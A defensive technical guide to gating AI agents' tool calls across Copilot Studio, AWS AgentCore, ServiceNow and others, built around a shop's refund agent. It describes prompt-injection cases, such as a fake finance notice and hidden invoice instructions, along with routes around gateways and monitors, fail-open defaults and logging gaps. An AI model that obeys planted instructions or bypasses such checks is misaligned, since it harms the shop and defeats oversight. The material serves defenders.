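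In Copilot Studio, a fixed rule is usually a condition in an agent flow, like the one that sent the $750 refund to a supervisor. The maker can set any limit there, including one on the total refunded for an order if the flow looks up earlier refunds. But the condition doesn't cover direct calls to the payment connector, and hooks, which are in preview, don't reliably catch them. For developers who write their own agents, Microsoft released the open-source Agent Governance Toolkit in April 2026. Dickson compares it with AgentCore Policy because both check an agent's actions from outside the agent.

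Where to put the limit depends partly on who should control it. A condition in a flow or script suits a maker who knows the refund process well. A rule at a gateway or on a table of records lets an administrator set one limit for many agents, including those whose makers never thought about limits.

### Calls that bypass the gateway

A policy engine can deny only the calls that reach it. AWS says that AgentCore Policy covers all tool traffic "routed through the Gateway", but a developer can build an agent that doesn't send all its traffic there. For example, an agent with a tool for running code and access to the payment system's password could write code that sends an $800 refund request directly to the payment system. The policy engine would never receive the request, so it couldn't deny or log it.

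A second gateway creates the same problem. The shop's developers might set one up for testing, connect it to the real payment system and never attach a policy engine. Calls sent through the second gateway would then reach the payment system unchecked, even if the first gateway's rules were flawless.

As with the approval flow, the shop can close most of these routes at the payment system by giving only the gateway the credentials for issuing refunds. It should then revoke any old passwords that developers have stored in the agent's code or settings. To test this, it can try to send a refund from the agent's environment without using the gateway.

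### Permitted calls that still do harm

Like narrow permissions, fixed rules still let some harmful calls through. Suppose a customer writes that someone else has taken over their account, and the agent emails the details of their latest order to the address on file. The tool is permitted and the address matches the customer's record, but the thief changed that address an hour ago. The shop could add a good rule that forbids emails to any address changed within the past day, but it would not stop a thief who waited two days.

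The text of an email is even harder to check with fixed rules. A rule can check the recipient and perhaps the length, but it can't judge whether the agent has promised a replacement that the shop doesn't have in stock. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* shows, using violent content as an example, that Cedar rules in AgentCore can use scores from a model-based check as conditions. The rule's threshold is fixed, but the model can get the score wrong.

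Bellamkonda distinguishes a refund limit, which the finance department can state as a number, from an instruction to use good judgment with upset customers, which a person has to interpret. The shop could try to turn that instruction into a rule by allowing an extra $20 for anyone who has complained twice, but customers would soon learn to complain twice to get the money.

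## Can a monitor stop a harmful action while the agent runs?

A $500 refund limit allows a $480 refund, even if the agent is issuing it only because the customer's ticket contains a fake notice from the finance department. A monitor might stop this refund. It examines a proposed tool call, often along with the conversation that led to it, and estimates whether the call is suspicious. Because this is only an estimate, a monitor will miss some harmful calls and block some harmless ones.

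Some monitors check only text, such as a user's message or an agent's reply, for offensive language or signs of an attack. Others check actions, meaning the tool the agent is about to use and its inputs. A text check might flag the fake notice when the agent reads it, while an action check might detect that the refund follows from the notice.

### How Copilot Studio consults a monitor

Copilot Studio has both kinds. Its built-in text check blocks prompt attacks by default. Administrators can also connect an external monitor that checks each tool call. Microsoft launched this feature as a public preview in September 2025 and still labeled it a preview in February 2026. The monitor can be Microsoft Defender, another company's security product or a program the organization wrote itself. Makers don't have to change their agents.

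Suppose the online shop runs its refund agent in Copilot Studio and connects a monitor:

1. The agent uses a tool to read the ticket with the fake notice, and the model proposes a $480 refund.
2. Before running the refund tool, Copilot Studio sends the monitor the tool's description and inputs, the recent messages, the results of earlier tools (including the ticket) and the model's reason for choosing the tool. It also identifies the agent, the user and any event trigger.
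3. The monitor answers "allow" or "block" and can add a reason.
4. If the answer is "allow", the refund goes through. If it is "block", the agent stops and tells the user that their message was blocked.

Microsoft's guide for developers gives the example of a user who asks an agent to email a customer. The proposed email has the right recipient, but its BCC field contains an attacker's address that the user never mentioned. The monitor blocks the email and gives the BCC address as the reason.

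Some monitors analyze only part of the information they receive. According to CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, the company's product analyzes only the tool's name and inputs. These would be the same for the $480 refund as for an honest customer's refund, so the product has little basis for telling them apart. Microsoft says Defender also uses the results of earlier steps and the user's context. A company choosing a monitor should ask which of this information the product analyzes.

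The monitor also can't change a call or pass it to a supervisor. This is a problem for companies that already use CrowdStrike to remove sensitive data from text, because if an administrator chooses an action that changes the data, CrowdStrike only reports the finding and allows the call. For example, a rule meant to remove card numbers from outgoing emails would let the emails go out with the numbers still in them.

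Copilot Studio uses the monitor only for agents that choose their own tools through generative orchestration, not for "classic" agents, which follow conversation paths a maker laid out. The organization also can't choose which data to share. Microsoft warns that an outside provider may process and store the data in another region, so the shop should check the provider's terms before sending it customers' tickets.

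### When the monitor doesn't answer

The monitor has one second to respond. This is too short for a person to review the action, so a monitor can't replace a human approval step. A custom monitor that uses a large language model to assess a long conversation might also be too slow.

Copilot Studio fails open by default, so the tool runs if the monitor is late or returns an error. In its launch post, Microsoft wrote that the agent "assumes approval" when no answer arrives in time, and mentioned no alternative. As of February 2026, the administrator's guide describes a setting for errors and late answers. Administrators can change it from the default, "Allow the agent to respond", to "Block the query", which makes the check fail closed.

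It is less clear whether "Block the query" works when the monitor answers late. A note in the same guide mentions only that the tool runs after one second without a decision. The developer's guide, as of June 2026, also treats a late answer as "allow". But CrowdStrike's guide, from November 2026, states that Copilot Studio applies whichever setting the administrator has chosen. The notes in Microsoft's guides probably predate the setting. An administrator can test this by connecting a test environment to a monitor that waits two seconds before answering, selecting "Block the query" and trying to issue a test refund.

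The choice between failing open and failing closed matters most during an outage. Suppose the monitor is down for an hour while the shop's agents attempt 200 tool calls. If the check fails open, all 200 run unchecked, but if it fails closed, it blocks them all, including the order lookups that tell customers where their parcels are.

The setting applies to a whole environment or group of environments, so the shop can't block an agent's refunds during an outage while still allowing its lookups. It could instead put the refund agent in an environment that fails closed, and use a separate agent that only answers delivery questions in an environment that fails open.

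Whether the monitor should fail open or closed also depends on the other gates. The payment system's cap of $500 per refund still applies when the monitor is down, so failing open might be acceptable for an agent that issues only a few small refunds a day. An IT agent that grants access to folders has no such cap, and an employee can usually wait an hour for a folder, so failing closed is the better choice for that agent.

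### Microsoft Defender

Microsoft describes three attacks that Defender can stop in Copilot Studio. In the first, a finance agent processes every email sent to a company's invoice address. An outsider sends what looks like an invoice, with hidden instructions to search the company's internal documents and email the results back. Defender blocks the search before it runs. In the second, an agent follows instructions planted in a shared document and reads a confidential file. Defender intervenes only when the agent tries to email the contents to an outside address, which still prevents the leak. In the third, someone questions a public chatbot to find out which tools it has, and Defender blocks the resulting tool calls.

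When Defender blocks a call, it also creates an alert for the security team. According to Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime*, the alerts appear in the Defender portal only if the organization has connected Defender to Microsoft 365. Without that connection, Defender still blocks calls, but the shop's security team could miss a series of blocked refunds, all from one customer.

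In an advance notice, Microsoft announced that from July 1, 2026, Defender's protection for Copilot Studio agents would require an Agent 365 license, and that organizations without one would lose it. The notice also describes real-time protection through an older product, Defender for Cloud Apps, as "unchanged" for organizations that continue to use it. This leaves it unclear whether an organization without the new license still has a working monitor. An administrator should check that the Defender portal shows the monitor as connected, then test whether it blocks anything. Palo Alto Networks' *Configure SaaS Agent Security as an External Threat Detection System* supplies a prompt for such a test, which the company's own monitor always blocks.

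In April, Microsoft (2026) announced a gateway for agents' tool calls in Agent 365, which gives Defender a second checkpoint. Trent, who writes a newsletter on Microsoft security, explains that the gateway covers Microsoft's Work IQ tools, which give agents access to Microsoft 365 data, and any MCP servers the customer registered with Agent 365. Calls to other tools don't pass through it.

Under this gateway's default rule, Defender records a suspicious call but lets it go ahead. An administrator has to create a custom rule to block such calls. According to Microsoft's notice, existing "Block" rules at the gateway would stop blocking on July 1, 2026, until someone redefined them under a new settings page.

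Defender offers less protection for agents built on other vendors' platforms. In November 2026, Microsoft released a preview that extends Defender's configuration checks to agents built on Amazon Bedrock and Google's platform. These checks can identify risky settings but don't stop tool calls.

### Guardrail scores in AWS policies

The model-based scores that Cedar rules can use as conditions come from Bedrock Guardrails, a set of checks for problems such as harmful content and exposed personal data. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced this feature in June, when it was available in five AWS regions.

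A guardrail check scores text between 0 and 1 but doesn't block anything itself. The policy engine compares the score with a threshold in the rule and denies the call if the score is too high. Classmethod lists default thresholds of 0.2 for harmful content, 0.4 for prompt attacks and 0.2 for sensitive information. Lowering a threshold blocks more calls, both harmful and harmless.

These checks score text, even though they run at a checkpoint for tool calls. Each rule specifies which field to score, such as the user's prompt. The shop's refund call contains only an order number and an amount, so it has no suspicious text to score. The notice is in the ticket, which the agent received earlier.

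Another type of rule scores a tool's output and withholds it if the score is too high. In Classmethod's test, such a rule withheld an agent's replies that contained an email address. The shop could use one to keep a customer from seeing a stranger's phone number. But the gateway applies this rule only after the tool has run, so using it on the refund tool would hide the confirmation without stopping the payment. The rule also failed on replies that the agent sent in pieces as it wrote them, and the gateway withheld all of these, including harmless ones.

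The checks can fail closed, meaning that the gateway blocks requests it can't check. When Classmethod wrote one rule to cover two model services, the gateway refused every request to one of them and returned an error that it couldn't evaluate a guardrail. Splitting the rule in two fixed this. The test doesn't show what happens if the guardrail service is slow or down, so a company should test that separately. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company that connects business systems, has its own gateway that can send messages between agents to Bedrock Guardrails, and it lets administrators choose what happens when that call fails. According to MuleSoft's *A2A v1 Bedrock Guardrails Policy*, the gateway returns an error when the call to Amazon fails only if the administrator has disabled the "fail-open" setting.

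Administrators should be careful about copying Classmethod's sample rules, which permit every action that no guardrail rule forbids and so give up default deny. The shop should keep its narrow permit rules and add guardrail rules to them.

### ServiceNow, Google and Salesforce

ServiceNow's monitor, AI Guardian, doesn't check MCP tools by default. To have them checked, an administrator has to turn on AI Guardian and also set the system property `mcp_guardian_check` to true. If the shop's refund tool is on an MCP server, turning on AI Guardian alone leaves its refunds unchecked.

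ServiceNow's settings reference doesn't specify what AI Guardian examines in an MCP call. It appears to be the new name for Now Assist Guardian, which checked text for offensive language, prompt injection and sensitive topics. Until a test shows otherwise, the shop should assume that AI Guardian is also a text check and won't flag a refund to the wrong customer.

Google's Model Armor also screens the text of prompts and responses for prompt injection, sensitive data, harmful content and dangerous links. Google has applied it to MCP tool calls and their results, so it might catch the fake notice when a tool returns the ticket, but it isn't designed to judge whether a customer deserves a refund.

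Salesforce's trust layer sits between Salesforce and the language model. It can mask personal data before a prompt reaches the model, and it scores the model's replies for toxic language. Neither feature checks whether an action is correct, so an agent could still issue a wrong $5,000 refund and confirm it in a polite message. To stop such a refund, a Salesforce administrator needs permissions, validation rules or an approval step.

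### Detection and false-alarm rates

None of the five vendors appears to have published a detection rate or false-alarm rate for its checks on agents' tool calls. Microsoft's three example attacks illustrate what Defender is meant to do, but they don't measure how often it succeeds.

The catch rate and the false-alarm rate both matter because most tool calls are harmless. Suppose the shop's agent makes 5,000 tool calls in a week, ten of which are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful calls and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would stop nine harmful calls and about 50 harmless ones. More than four out of five blocks would affect honest customers. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the monitor would block about five harmless calls, and the shop could have someone review every block.

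The only figures in this area come from very small tests. Classmethod sent AWS's content filter a threat of violence in Japanese four times, and the filter blocked it three times. An English threat was blocked in all six attempts, three on each of two model services. Ten attempts with two sentences are too few to establish a detection rate, and they tested violent language, not refunds. But the Japanese results show that a filter can block a text on one attempt and miss it on another, so one successful test doesn't show that a monitor is reliable.

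A company can measure how often a monitor misses attacks and raises false alarms by running it without blocking. AWS recommends logging the scores first, then counting both kinds of error at several thresholds. For agents on employees' own computers, Microsoft advises starting Defender in audit mode to check its accuracy. The shop would also need to include some made-up attacks, with the payment step disabled, since an ordinary week of tickets might not contain a real one.

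## What gates an agent that starts with no user present?

An event-triggered agent starts when something happens in another system or at a set time, so there may be nobody using it. A $500 cap in the payment system and a policy engine's rules still apply, but inline confirmation and end-user permissions both depend on a person who is using the agent.

### What a trigger passes to the agent

In Copilot Studio, a maker picks an event to trigger the agent, such as a new file in OneDrive, a completed task in Planner or the end of a ten-minute interval. When the event occurs, the trigger sends the agent a message called a payload. According to Microsoft, the payload contains data about the event and can include the maker's instructions for handling it. The agent then chooses among its tools, much as it would if a user had typed the message.

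Suppose the online shop connects its refund agent to the support mailbox. A customer writes at 3 a.m. that an $80 pair of headphones arrived broken. The trigger passes the email to the agent, which looks up the order, issues the refund and replies, all without an employee reading the exchange.

An email with the fake notice from the finance department takes the same route. The shop can at least make people on its website verify their identity before the agent acts for them, but anyone who knows the address can start an agent that is triggered by email. An attacker can send a thousand emails overnight to find out which wording works.

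The default payload can make this worse. For Microsoft's trigger on new or changed database rows, it is "Use content from Body". If the shop's software copies customers' emails into those rows, the model receives an instruction to use text that a stranger wrote. Microsoft advises makers to narrow the conditions that activate a trigger and to tell the agent how to handle the data. The shop could accept only emails from addresses in its customer database, which would keep out most strangers but not a dishonest customer.

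### The maker's account at night

Event triggers in Copilot Studio sign in with the maker's account, so makers can set triggers only on systems they can access. For the agent to run on its own, every tool that requires a sign-in must also use the maker's credentials, because no user is there to sign in. So if the head of support built the refund agent, it runs overnight with the head of support's $5,000 cap.

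Anyone who can chat with the same agent gets that cap too. Microsoft's *Add an event trigger* describes a warning about this that appears before publication, but only the maker sees it, and it doesn't block anything. Microsoft's planned control against sharing such agents was due in preview on July 24, 2026, according to a notice reposted by itelio. Until an administrator has confirmed that this control works in their environment, the simplest precaution is to keep triggered agents separate from the ones people chat with.

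Microsoft has repeatedly announced an alternative in which triggers use each end user's credentials. A notice of May 3, 2025, reposted in cloudscout.one's *Configure triggers with end user credentials for seamless event driven automation* (2025), set general availability for June 2. In September 2025, Microsoft moved the feature to its next release wave. Collab365's *Microsoft to give Copilot agents control of web browsers and desktop apps* later listed a preview for March 2026, but the feature was missing from Microsoft's list of planned releases by June. According to documentation from that month, triggers could still use only the maker's account.

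The next announcements came in July 2026. A notice reposted by itelio listed a public preview for July 30, but a Microsoft roadmap entry, apparently about the same feature, listed the preview for August and general availability for January 2027.

As of early December 2026, an administrator should assume that event triggers run on the maker's account, because end-user credentials are at most a preview option. According to the July notice, existing triggers built on Power Automate will continue to work as they do today, so a maker who wants to use end-user credentials with an old agent will probably have to rebuild the trigger.

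End-user credentials would suit an agent that sorts a junior employee's own tickets in the background. The employee would connect an account once, and the agent would then be subject to that account's $100 cap. These credentials wouldn't help with emails from customers, because customers have no accounts in the payment system.

An account for the agent itself would fit that job better. It could have a $500 cap, and it would remain after the maker leaves the company. Moore announced Copilot Studio's agent accounts together with triggers for agents on the newer harness (the software that runs the agent and calls its model and tools). Microsoft's *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?* explains that supported agents can use these accounts to join Teams and Outlook. An administrator should still check which account each tool uses and whether people outside the company can email the agent.

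### ServiceNow's system session

ServiceNow agents can start when someone creates or updates a record, when an email arrives, or on a schedule. In each case, the agent has no individual user whose identity it could take on. ServiceNow calls this context a "system session" and says that role filtering still applies.

The list of approved roles matters more in a system session, because no employee's own limits apply and the list may be the only thing that narrows the agent's permissions. A builder who left the list long, assuming most users have few roles, should shorten it before adding a trigger. An agent that runs as an AI user doesn't have this filter.

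The access control list offers little help here. It can restrict the refund agent to support staff, but a customer's email still starts the agent by creating a record that triggers it.

Nobody is likely to switch on one of ServiceNow's ready-made IT agents by accident. These workflows are read-only, according to ServiceNow's *Important considerations for using Now Assist for IT Service Management* (November 2025). To let one run on its own, a customer has to duplicate it, then activate the copy, all its agents and the trigger.

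### When a call needs a person and nobody is there

In Copilot Studio, a tool call that needs a person's answer generally fails if no one responds. If a tool lacks working credentials or needs information from the user, the agent sends a message asking for them. Microsoft states that the agent can't continue the session without an answer.

For a refund, this is safer than going ahead, but it doesn't undo earlier steps. If the agent has already emailed the customer that the money is on its way, the customer is left expecting a refund that hasn't been issued. The maker should put the email after the payment. For agents meant to run autonomously, Microsoft advises giving every action working maker credentials that require no user input. Makers can also instruct the agent not to ask users for credentials. This makes the agent more reliable but removes a point at which an unattended agent would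 have stopped.

It isn't clear how Microsoft's planned approval switch for individual tools would work when a trigger starts the agent. The switch sends the approval request to the channel where people use the agent, and an agent that only processes a mailbox may not have one.

In ServiceNow, a supervised tool requires approval from the person who made the request or the employee handling it. That person responds in a chat panel or through ServiceNow's virtual agent, according to a January 2026 guide to loops by TJL, a ServiceNow employee. A refund proposed at 3 a.m. should therefore wait until one of them responds, unless an administrator has set the system property that overrides supervision. The shop should test what happens if nobody ever responds.

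On AWS, another program, such as a scheduled Lambda function, usually starts the agent. In Bedrock Agents Classic, that program also receives the confirmation request, and the action runs only if the program confirms it. If the program has no code to handle the request, the refund isn't paid. The greater danger is that a developer, tired of unfinished jobs, makes the program confirm everything. The service would then receive a confirmation for each refund, although no person had seen any of them. Google's Agent Development Kit has the same problem because it also sends confirmation requests to the application that runs the agent. AgentCore Policy only allows or denies a call, so there is no confirmation request for a program to approve automatically.

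Salesforce customers can start an Agentforce agent from an automated flow, for example when a record changes. It is unclear whether an action that requires the user's confirmation would then wait, fail or run. A builder can find out by requiring confirmation for a harmless action, such as adding a note to a test record, and starting the agent from a flow.

### How far a looping agent gets

An agent with a trigger can also start itself. In TJL's example, a new IT incident starts an agent that writes a suggested solution into the incident's notes. The agent also has a trigger for updated records, so its note starts it again and it writes another suggestion. If the shop's agent recorded a $20 goodwill credit in the same way, each note would lead to another credit.

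ServiceNow has several numeric limits that can slow or stop such an agent. The defaults below come from ServiceNow's reference page, and administrators can change them.

| Limit | What it counts | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Update check | Runs of the same agent for the same objective on one record | 5 in 15 minutes |
| Create check | Runs of the same agent for the same objective, across records | 50 in 15 minutes |
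| Scheduled trigger | Records processed each time the schedule starts the agent | 10 |
| Repeated tool | Uses of the same tool in a row | 7 |

The first two are easy to misread. The create check counts runs of the agent, although ServiceNow describes it as a limit on "matching executions creating records", which sounds like a cap of 50 new records. A single run may create several records or issue several refunds.

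The update check works well against an ordinary loop. The shop's agent runs five times on the ticket and grants $100 instead of $20. ServiceNow then aborts the sixth run. That run adds no note to trigger a seventh, so the loop probably ends there.

It works less well if something else keeps updating the ticket. For example, if a parcel-tracking program writes a new status every minute, the agent can run five times every 15 minutes, or 480 times a day. At $20 a run, the shop would lose $9,600 a day on a single ticket.

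The create check applies to agents that process many records. In TJL's example, a program sends an agent 60 records at once, and the agent processes only 50 of them. If these were refund requests and the agent wrongly paid $400 on each, the shop would lose $20,000 before the limit took effect, and the agent could start again in the next 15 minutes. If each run used the refund tool seven times, the shop would lose $140,000. An agent that alternated between two tools might never reach the limit of seven, since that counts only consecutive uses.

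This limit can also disrupt legitimate work. If 60 customers write in after a weekend and the shop sends all their tickets to the agent at once, ten customers get no answer until somebody finds their tickets and runs the agent again.

Scheduled triggers have the tightest limit, at ten records each time the agent starts. An agent that starts once a day and issues one $400 refund per record can therefore pay out at most $4,000 a day. But for larger batches, TJL recommends a scheduled flow or script that calls the agent separately for each record. A shop that does this would presumably face the limit of 50 runs instead of the limit of ten records.

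Copilot Studio relies more on usage quotas. If triggers fire often enough to exceed the agent's quota, Microsoft may slow the agent down. But the quota is meant to protect Microsoft's service from overload. A trigger that fires every ten minutes sends the agent 144 messages a day, well below the quota, and each message could lead to a wrong refund.

### ServiceNow's kill switch

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Your company's AI could delete everything in 9 seconds*, reported that ServiceNow wants to be the "kill switch" for companies' AI. Its product for this is AI Control Tower, which oversees AI systems and, according to Techzine, is meant to shut down AI processes, including some that run outside ServiceNow's platform. ServiceNow also uses the name "kill switch" for a much slower feature that monitors for triggers that fire too often.

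According to ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents*, updated on June 4, 2026, the platform adds a row to an audit table each time a trigger fires. Once a day, a scheduled job looks for triggers that have fired at least five times on each of at least 25 records within 24 hours. The job sends a warning email each day it finds this pattern. On the third consecutive day, it can also turn the trigger off, but only in "enforce" mode. The default mode is "warn_only".

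Even in enforce mode, a trigger has to fire at least 375 times (five times a day on each of 25 records for three days) before the kill switch stops it. If each run issued a $400 refund, the shop would have lost $150,000 by then. The kill switch would never stop the agent that runs 480 times a day on one ticket, because the minimum is 25 records. It would also miss an agent that issues a single wrong refund on each of 10,000 tickets. ServiceNow designed the kill switch to keep customers from wasting "assists", its billing unit for AI, and it's better suited to that than to stopping harmful actions.

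The warnings go to the creators of the trigger and of its associated agents and workflows. If those people have left the company or are on vacation, an administrator might not hear about the problem. ServiceNow lists the subject line "Trigger inactive" for the third email and doesn't give a different one for warn-only mode, so a maker might conclude that the agent has stopped while it is still running. The maker can check by opening the trigger.

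An administrator can lower the thresholds but must enter both time settings in minutes. The default window is 1,440 minutes (24 hours), and the default period is 4,320 minutes (three days). Shortening the window doesn't make the kill switch react within the hour, because the job that checks the audit table runs only once a day.

ServiceNow has a separate alert for sudden increases in assist usage. By default, it checks every three hours and sends a notification if usage has risen by at least 50% and reached at least 5,000 assists. The alert doesn't stop a large loop, but it could warn the shop about one earlier.

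Someone has to step in by hand to stop a loop immediately. TJL advises deactivating the trigger first, then finding and canceling the runs still in progress, because turning off a trigger prevents new runs but may leave current ones in progress. The builder should find out why the loop started before turning the trigger on again. Reactivating it resets the kill switch's count to the first day, so an unfixed loop would have another three days to run.

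### Designs that don't need a user

**A named owner can still make the decision when a trigger starts the agent.** The agent calls a flow that asks a supervisor and waits for an answer, as with the $750 television. The flow's deadline matters more for unattended work because, without one, a request from Friday night may still be open on Monday, when the supervisor has 80 others to read.

**An administrator can limit the agent to drafting.** The agent can read the email, look up the order and write a proposed reply and refund into the ticket for an employee to approve. A planted notice can then produce a bad draft but can't move money. TJL describes a version of this design that also prevents loops. A trigger starts the agent only for tickets assigned to a particular group. Early in its run, the agent reassigns the ticket to a group of employees, and it adds its recommendation to the notes.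 The ticket no longer meets the trigger's condition, so the note doesn't start the agent again.

Copilot Studio's workflows allow a compromise between drafting and full automation. A maker can combine a trigger, fixed connector actions and an agent on one canvas, according to a Microsoft notice, reposted by itelio, that gave August 3, 2026, as the general availability date. The shop could use the agent only to extract the order number and the customer's reason from an email. Fixed steps would then look up the price, pay small refunds and send large ones to a supervisor. The agent would have no refund tool, so a fake notice about a higher limit would have no effect, although a false story about broken headphones would still work.

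Besides setting a daily dollar limit in the payment system, the shop can limit how often one sender can start the agent. One run per customer per hour would hardly inconvenience someone with a broken television, but it would make testing a thousand versions of a planted notice much slower. This limit should be enforced before the agent starts, not written into its instructions.

Administrators can limit which tools an unattended agent has. An agent that answers daytime chats may need a refund tool, while the agent that sorts the mailbox at night may not. Giving the second agent fewer tools is easier than writing instructions about when to use them. Microsoft recommends a short list of permitted connectors and actions for each environment, which limits what an agent can reach even if its account later gains more permissions. The hooks that Gomez describes can check the remaining tool calls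 without a user, but they allow a call when the hook itself fails, so they're a poor choice as the only gate on a large refund.

An administrator can try to forbid unattended starts in Copilot Studio with a data policy that blocks event triggers, but this may not prevent all of them. Gomez describes two other routes. A Power Automate flow can call an agent on the standard harness through the Copilot Studio connector, and a Copilot Studio workflow can call one on the newer harness through an agent node. Either could run every night without an event trigger on the agent itself. ServiceNow's flows and scripts can also call agents directly, and the kill switch probably misses those calls because it counts triggers that fire. An administrator who wants to forbid unattended starts should therefore try to start a test agent by each route.

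Forbidding triggers does little harm when an agent grants access to folders, because a contractor who asks for access at 3 a.m. can usually wait until an employee starts the agent in the morning. The shop would find it harder to give up triggers for its refund agent, which it bought to answer customers in the evening, when most of them write. It could let the agent reply to those emails at night and leave the payments for the morning.

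## What do the audit logs record, and what do they miss?

If the refund agent pays a wrong refund at 3 a.m., no employee sees it happen, so the online shop has to reconstruct it from logs. The shop needs records of the agent's tool calls, the decisions that allowed them, and changes to the agent's configuration. A platform may keep only one of these records by default.

### Investigating a wrong $480 refund

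Suppose the finance department discovers in March that the agent refunded $480 in January to a customer whose ticket contained the fake notice.

| Record | What an investigator needs from it |
|---|---|
| Configuration changes | The version of the agent that was running, who last changed its instructions, tools, account or limits, and the old and new values |
| Tool calls | The time, the tool, the order number, the amount, the account used, the result, and the ticket the agent had read beforehand |
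| Decisions | The rule that allowed the call, any answer from a monitor, and the name of any approver with the request as that person saw it |

The payment system shows only that the shop paid out $480 one night under a certain account. The other records help the shop decide what to fix. If an employee raised the agent's limit from $400 to $500 the day before, the shop should find out why. If the limit had always been $500, the rule worked as written and the shop needs a different check. If a supervisor approved the refund, the investigator needs to know whether the approval request included the ticket with the notice.

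### Microsoft Purview and Application Insights

Purview, Microsoft's compliance service, logs changes to Copilot Studio agents by default. The logged events include creating, publishing and sharing an agent, changing how its users sign in, and updating components such as topics. According to Microsoft, administrators can't stop the collection of this data, but they can disable the audit log in Purview. In late 2025, Microsoft extended the log to actions that administrators take on agents in the Microsoft 365 admin center. Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* lists deploying and removing agents among these actions, but the tests it describes produced entries only for Copilot Studio agents.

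Purview also logs conversations. Each entry can contain the user, the agent's ID and version, and the files or emails that the agent accessed. One field records whether Microsoft detected a prompt injection in those files or emails, which could lead an investigator to a planted notice, but it won't flag an attack that Microsoft missed. Microsoft's list of common fields doesn't include a tool's inputs, such as the $480. The entry contains an ID for the transcript but not the text of the conversation. Another Purview tool tries to retrieve the text, unless the organization has set its retention period to zero days.

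The shop's website agent probably leaves no conversation entries in Purview, because Microsoft logs these conversations only when the user has signed in, and the shop's customers have no Microsoft accounts. According to Microsoft's *Observability integration for Copilot Studio*, Agent 365 also covers only authenticated sessions, and the integration shortens long tool inputs and excludes agents whose names are longer than 42 characters, such as "Customer Refunds and Replacements Assistant", which has 43.

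For a public agent, the shop can connect Application Insights, a monitoring service in Microsoft's Azure cloud that isn't connected by default. It can capture customers' messages, the agent's replies and other events, and a maker can add custom entries, such as the order number and amount of each refund. These records don't fully explain why the agent acted. A moderator from Microsoft's external staff wrote on Microsoft's question-and-answer forum in June 2026 that Application Insights doesn't expose intermediate search queries or the hidden logic Copilot Studio uses to direct the agent. An investigator may therefore see that the agent read the notice and then paid, but have to infer that the notice caused the payment.

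### The Defender agent inventory

An inventory lists an organization's agents and their configurations. Microsoft Defender's inventory, which is in preview, covers agents registered with Agent 365, including some from other vendors. Microsoft stores repeated snapshots of each agent's sign-in settings, access controls, tools and knowledge sources. If the January snapshots show that the refund agent gained a tool on the 14th, the investigator can start from that date even if the audit log has no entry for the change. A change made and reversed between two snapshots wouldn't appear.

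The inventory is off until one administrator enables it in Defender and another enables it in the Power Platform admin center, according to Microsoft's *Discover and protect your Copilot Studio AI Agents (Preview)*. The organization also needs an Agent 365 license, or licenses for both Defender for Cloud Apps and Copilot Studio. An organization that turns on the inventory after discovering the refund in March won't get snapshots from January.

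### Datadog's test of Copilot Studio

The security company Datadog found that the Purview log was less complete than Microsoft's documentation suggested. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) describes how the company created a test agent, then changed its sign-in settings, changed its Application Insights settings, shared it and published it. Microsoft documents a log entry for each of the last four actions, but Purview had logged only the agent's creation after 24 hours.

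- **August 29, 2025:** Datadog identified the gaps. It reported them to Microsoft on September 2.
- **September 15:** Microsoft confirmed that it could reproduce the fault. It later rated the severity "Important".
- **October 15:** Datadog verified that all four entries now appeared. Microsoft had made the fix by October 5.
- **November 13:** Datadog reported that two of the four were missing again, those for changes to sign-in settings and to Application Insights.
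- **December 16:** Microsoft said that another fix was in development and would be ready around January 15.
- **January 16, 2026:** One of the two entries appeared some of the time.
- **March 2:** Microsoft replied that its engineers could not reproduce the behavior.

Datadog still considered both entries unreliable when it published its findings on March 10. Neither company appears to have published a later result as of early December 2026.

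Datadog sells security monitoring, so it benefits from attention to such gaps, but Microsoft reproduced the original fault, which confirms that it was real. The evidence for the relapse is weaker because Datadog observed it and Microsoft didn't, though an intermittent fault could explain the difference. In a separate post on Microsoft's forum, *Copilot Studio Auditing*, sachinajjaplar (2026) reports changing an agent's sign-in settings in a test tenant that February. The log recorded the change as an update to the agent's icon. This is one post about one tenant, but an investigator who searched that log for sign-in changes would have found nothing and might have concluded that nobody had made any.

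The two unreliable entries matter more than most because sign-in settings determine whether strangers can use an agent, and Application Insights may hold the only record of what they said to it. Until an organization has tested whether its own tenant logs these changes, it shouldn't treat a missing entry as proof that a setting didn't change. The Defender snapshots are a second source for the sign-in settings.

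### ServiceNow's execution tables

ServiceNow stores an agent's activity in ordinary tables on the customer's instance. An investigator can start with the conversation, find its execution plan, and look up the plan's tasks and tool executions. Another table contains the messages between the agent and people. ServiceNow also links each task to the logs of its language-model calls, so the investigator can see how many times the agent called the model before it made a payment.

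These tables come with the product, so nobody has to switch them on. However, they may not record who approved a supervised tool call. ServiceNow's reference page doesn't mention a field for the approver, although that person's reply may be among the messages. The shop can check by approving a test refund and looking for the approver's name.

The viewer role lets an auditor read the tables without changing them. But the main admin role, which the agent's builder may hold, can delete the application's records, and ServiceNow doesn't exempt the execution tables. An organization that wants evidence its builders can't delete should regularly copy the records to a system those builders don't control.

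ServiceNow has a general audit history for configuration changes. Administrators turn it on table by table, so they should check that it covers the tables for agents, their tools and their triggers.

### AWS gateway logs and policy traces

An AgentCore gateway provides only metrics by default, such as the number of calls, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore generated observability data*. The shop would know that its agent had made 300 calls in a night, but not that one was a $480 refund. To see the refund, it has to turn on the gateway's invocation logs and choose where to store them. AWS added these logs in September 2025 (AWS, 2025).

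In *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*, Kanno (2025) tested what these logs contain, using the preview version of the policy engine in log-only mode with a refund limit of $1,000. Kanno requested refunds of $500 and $2,000, and both went through, as they should in that mode. The gateway log recorded the tool's name and the amount and result of each refund, but not whether the rules would have allowed or denied it.

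The decisions were in the traces, which follow a single request through the different parts of a system. The trace for the $2,000 refund included the decision, "DENY", and the reason, that no rule permitted the call, but not the amount. To see both what the agent requested and what the engine decided, an investigator has to match the log entry with its trace by their shared ID. Traces also require a one-time setup. Without it, a company testing its rules in log-only mode couldn't look up the result of any particular call.

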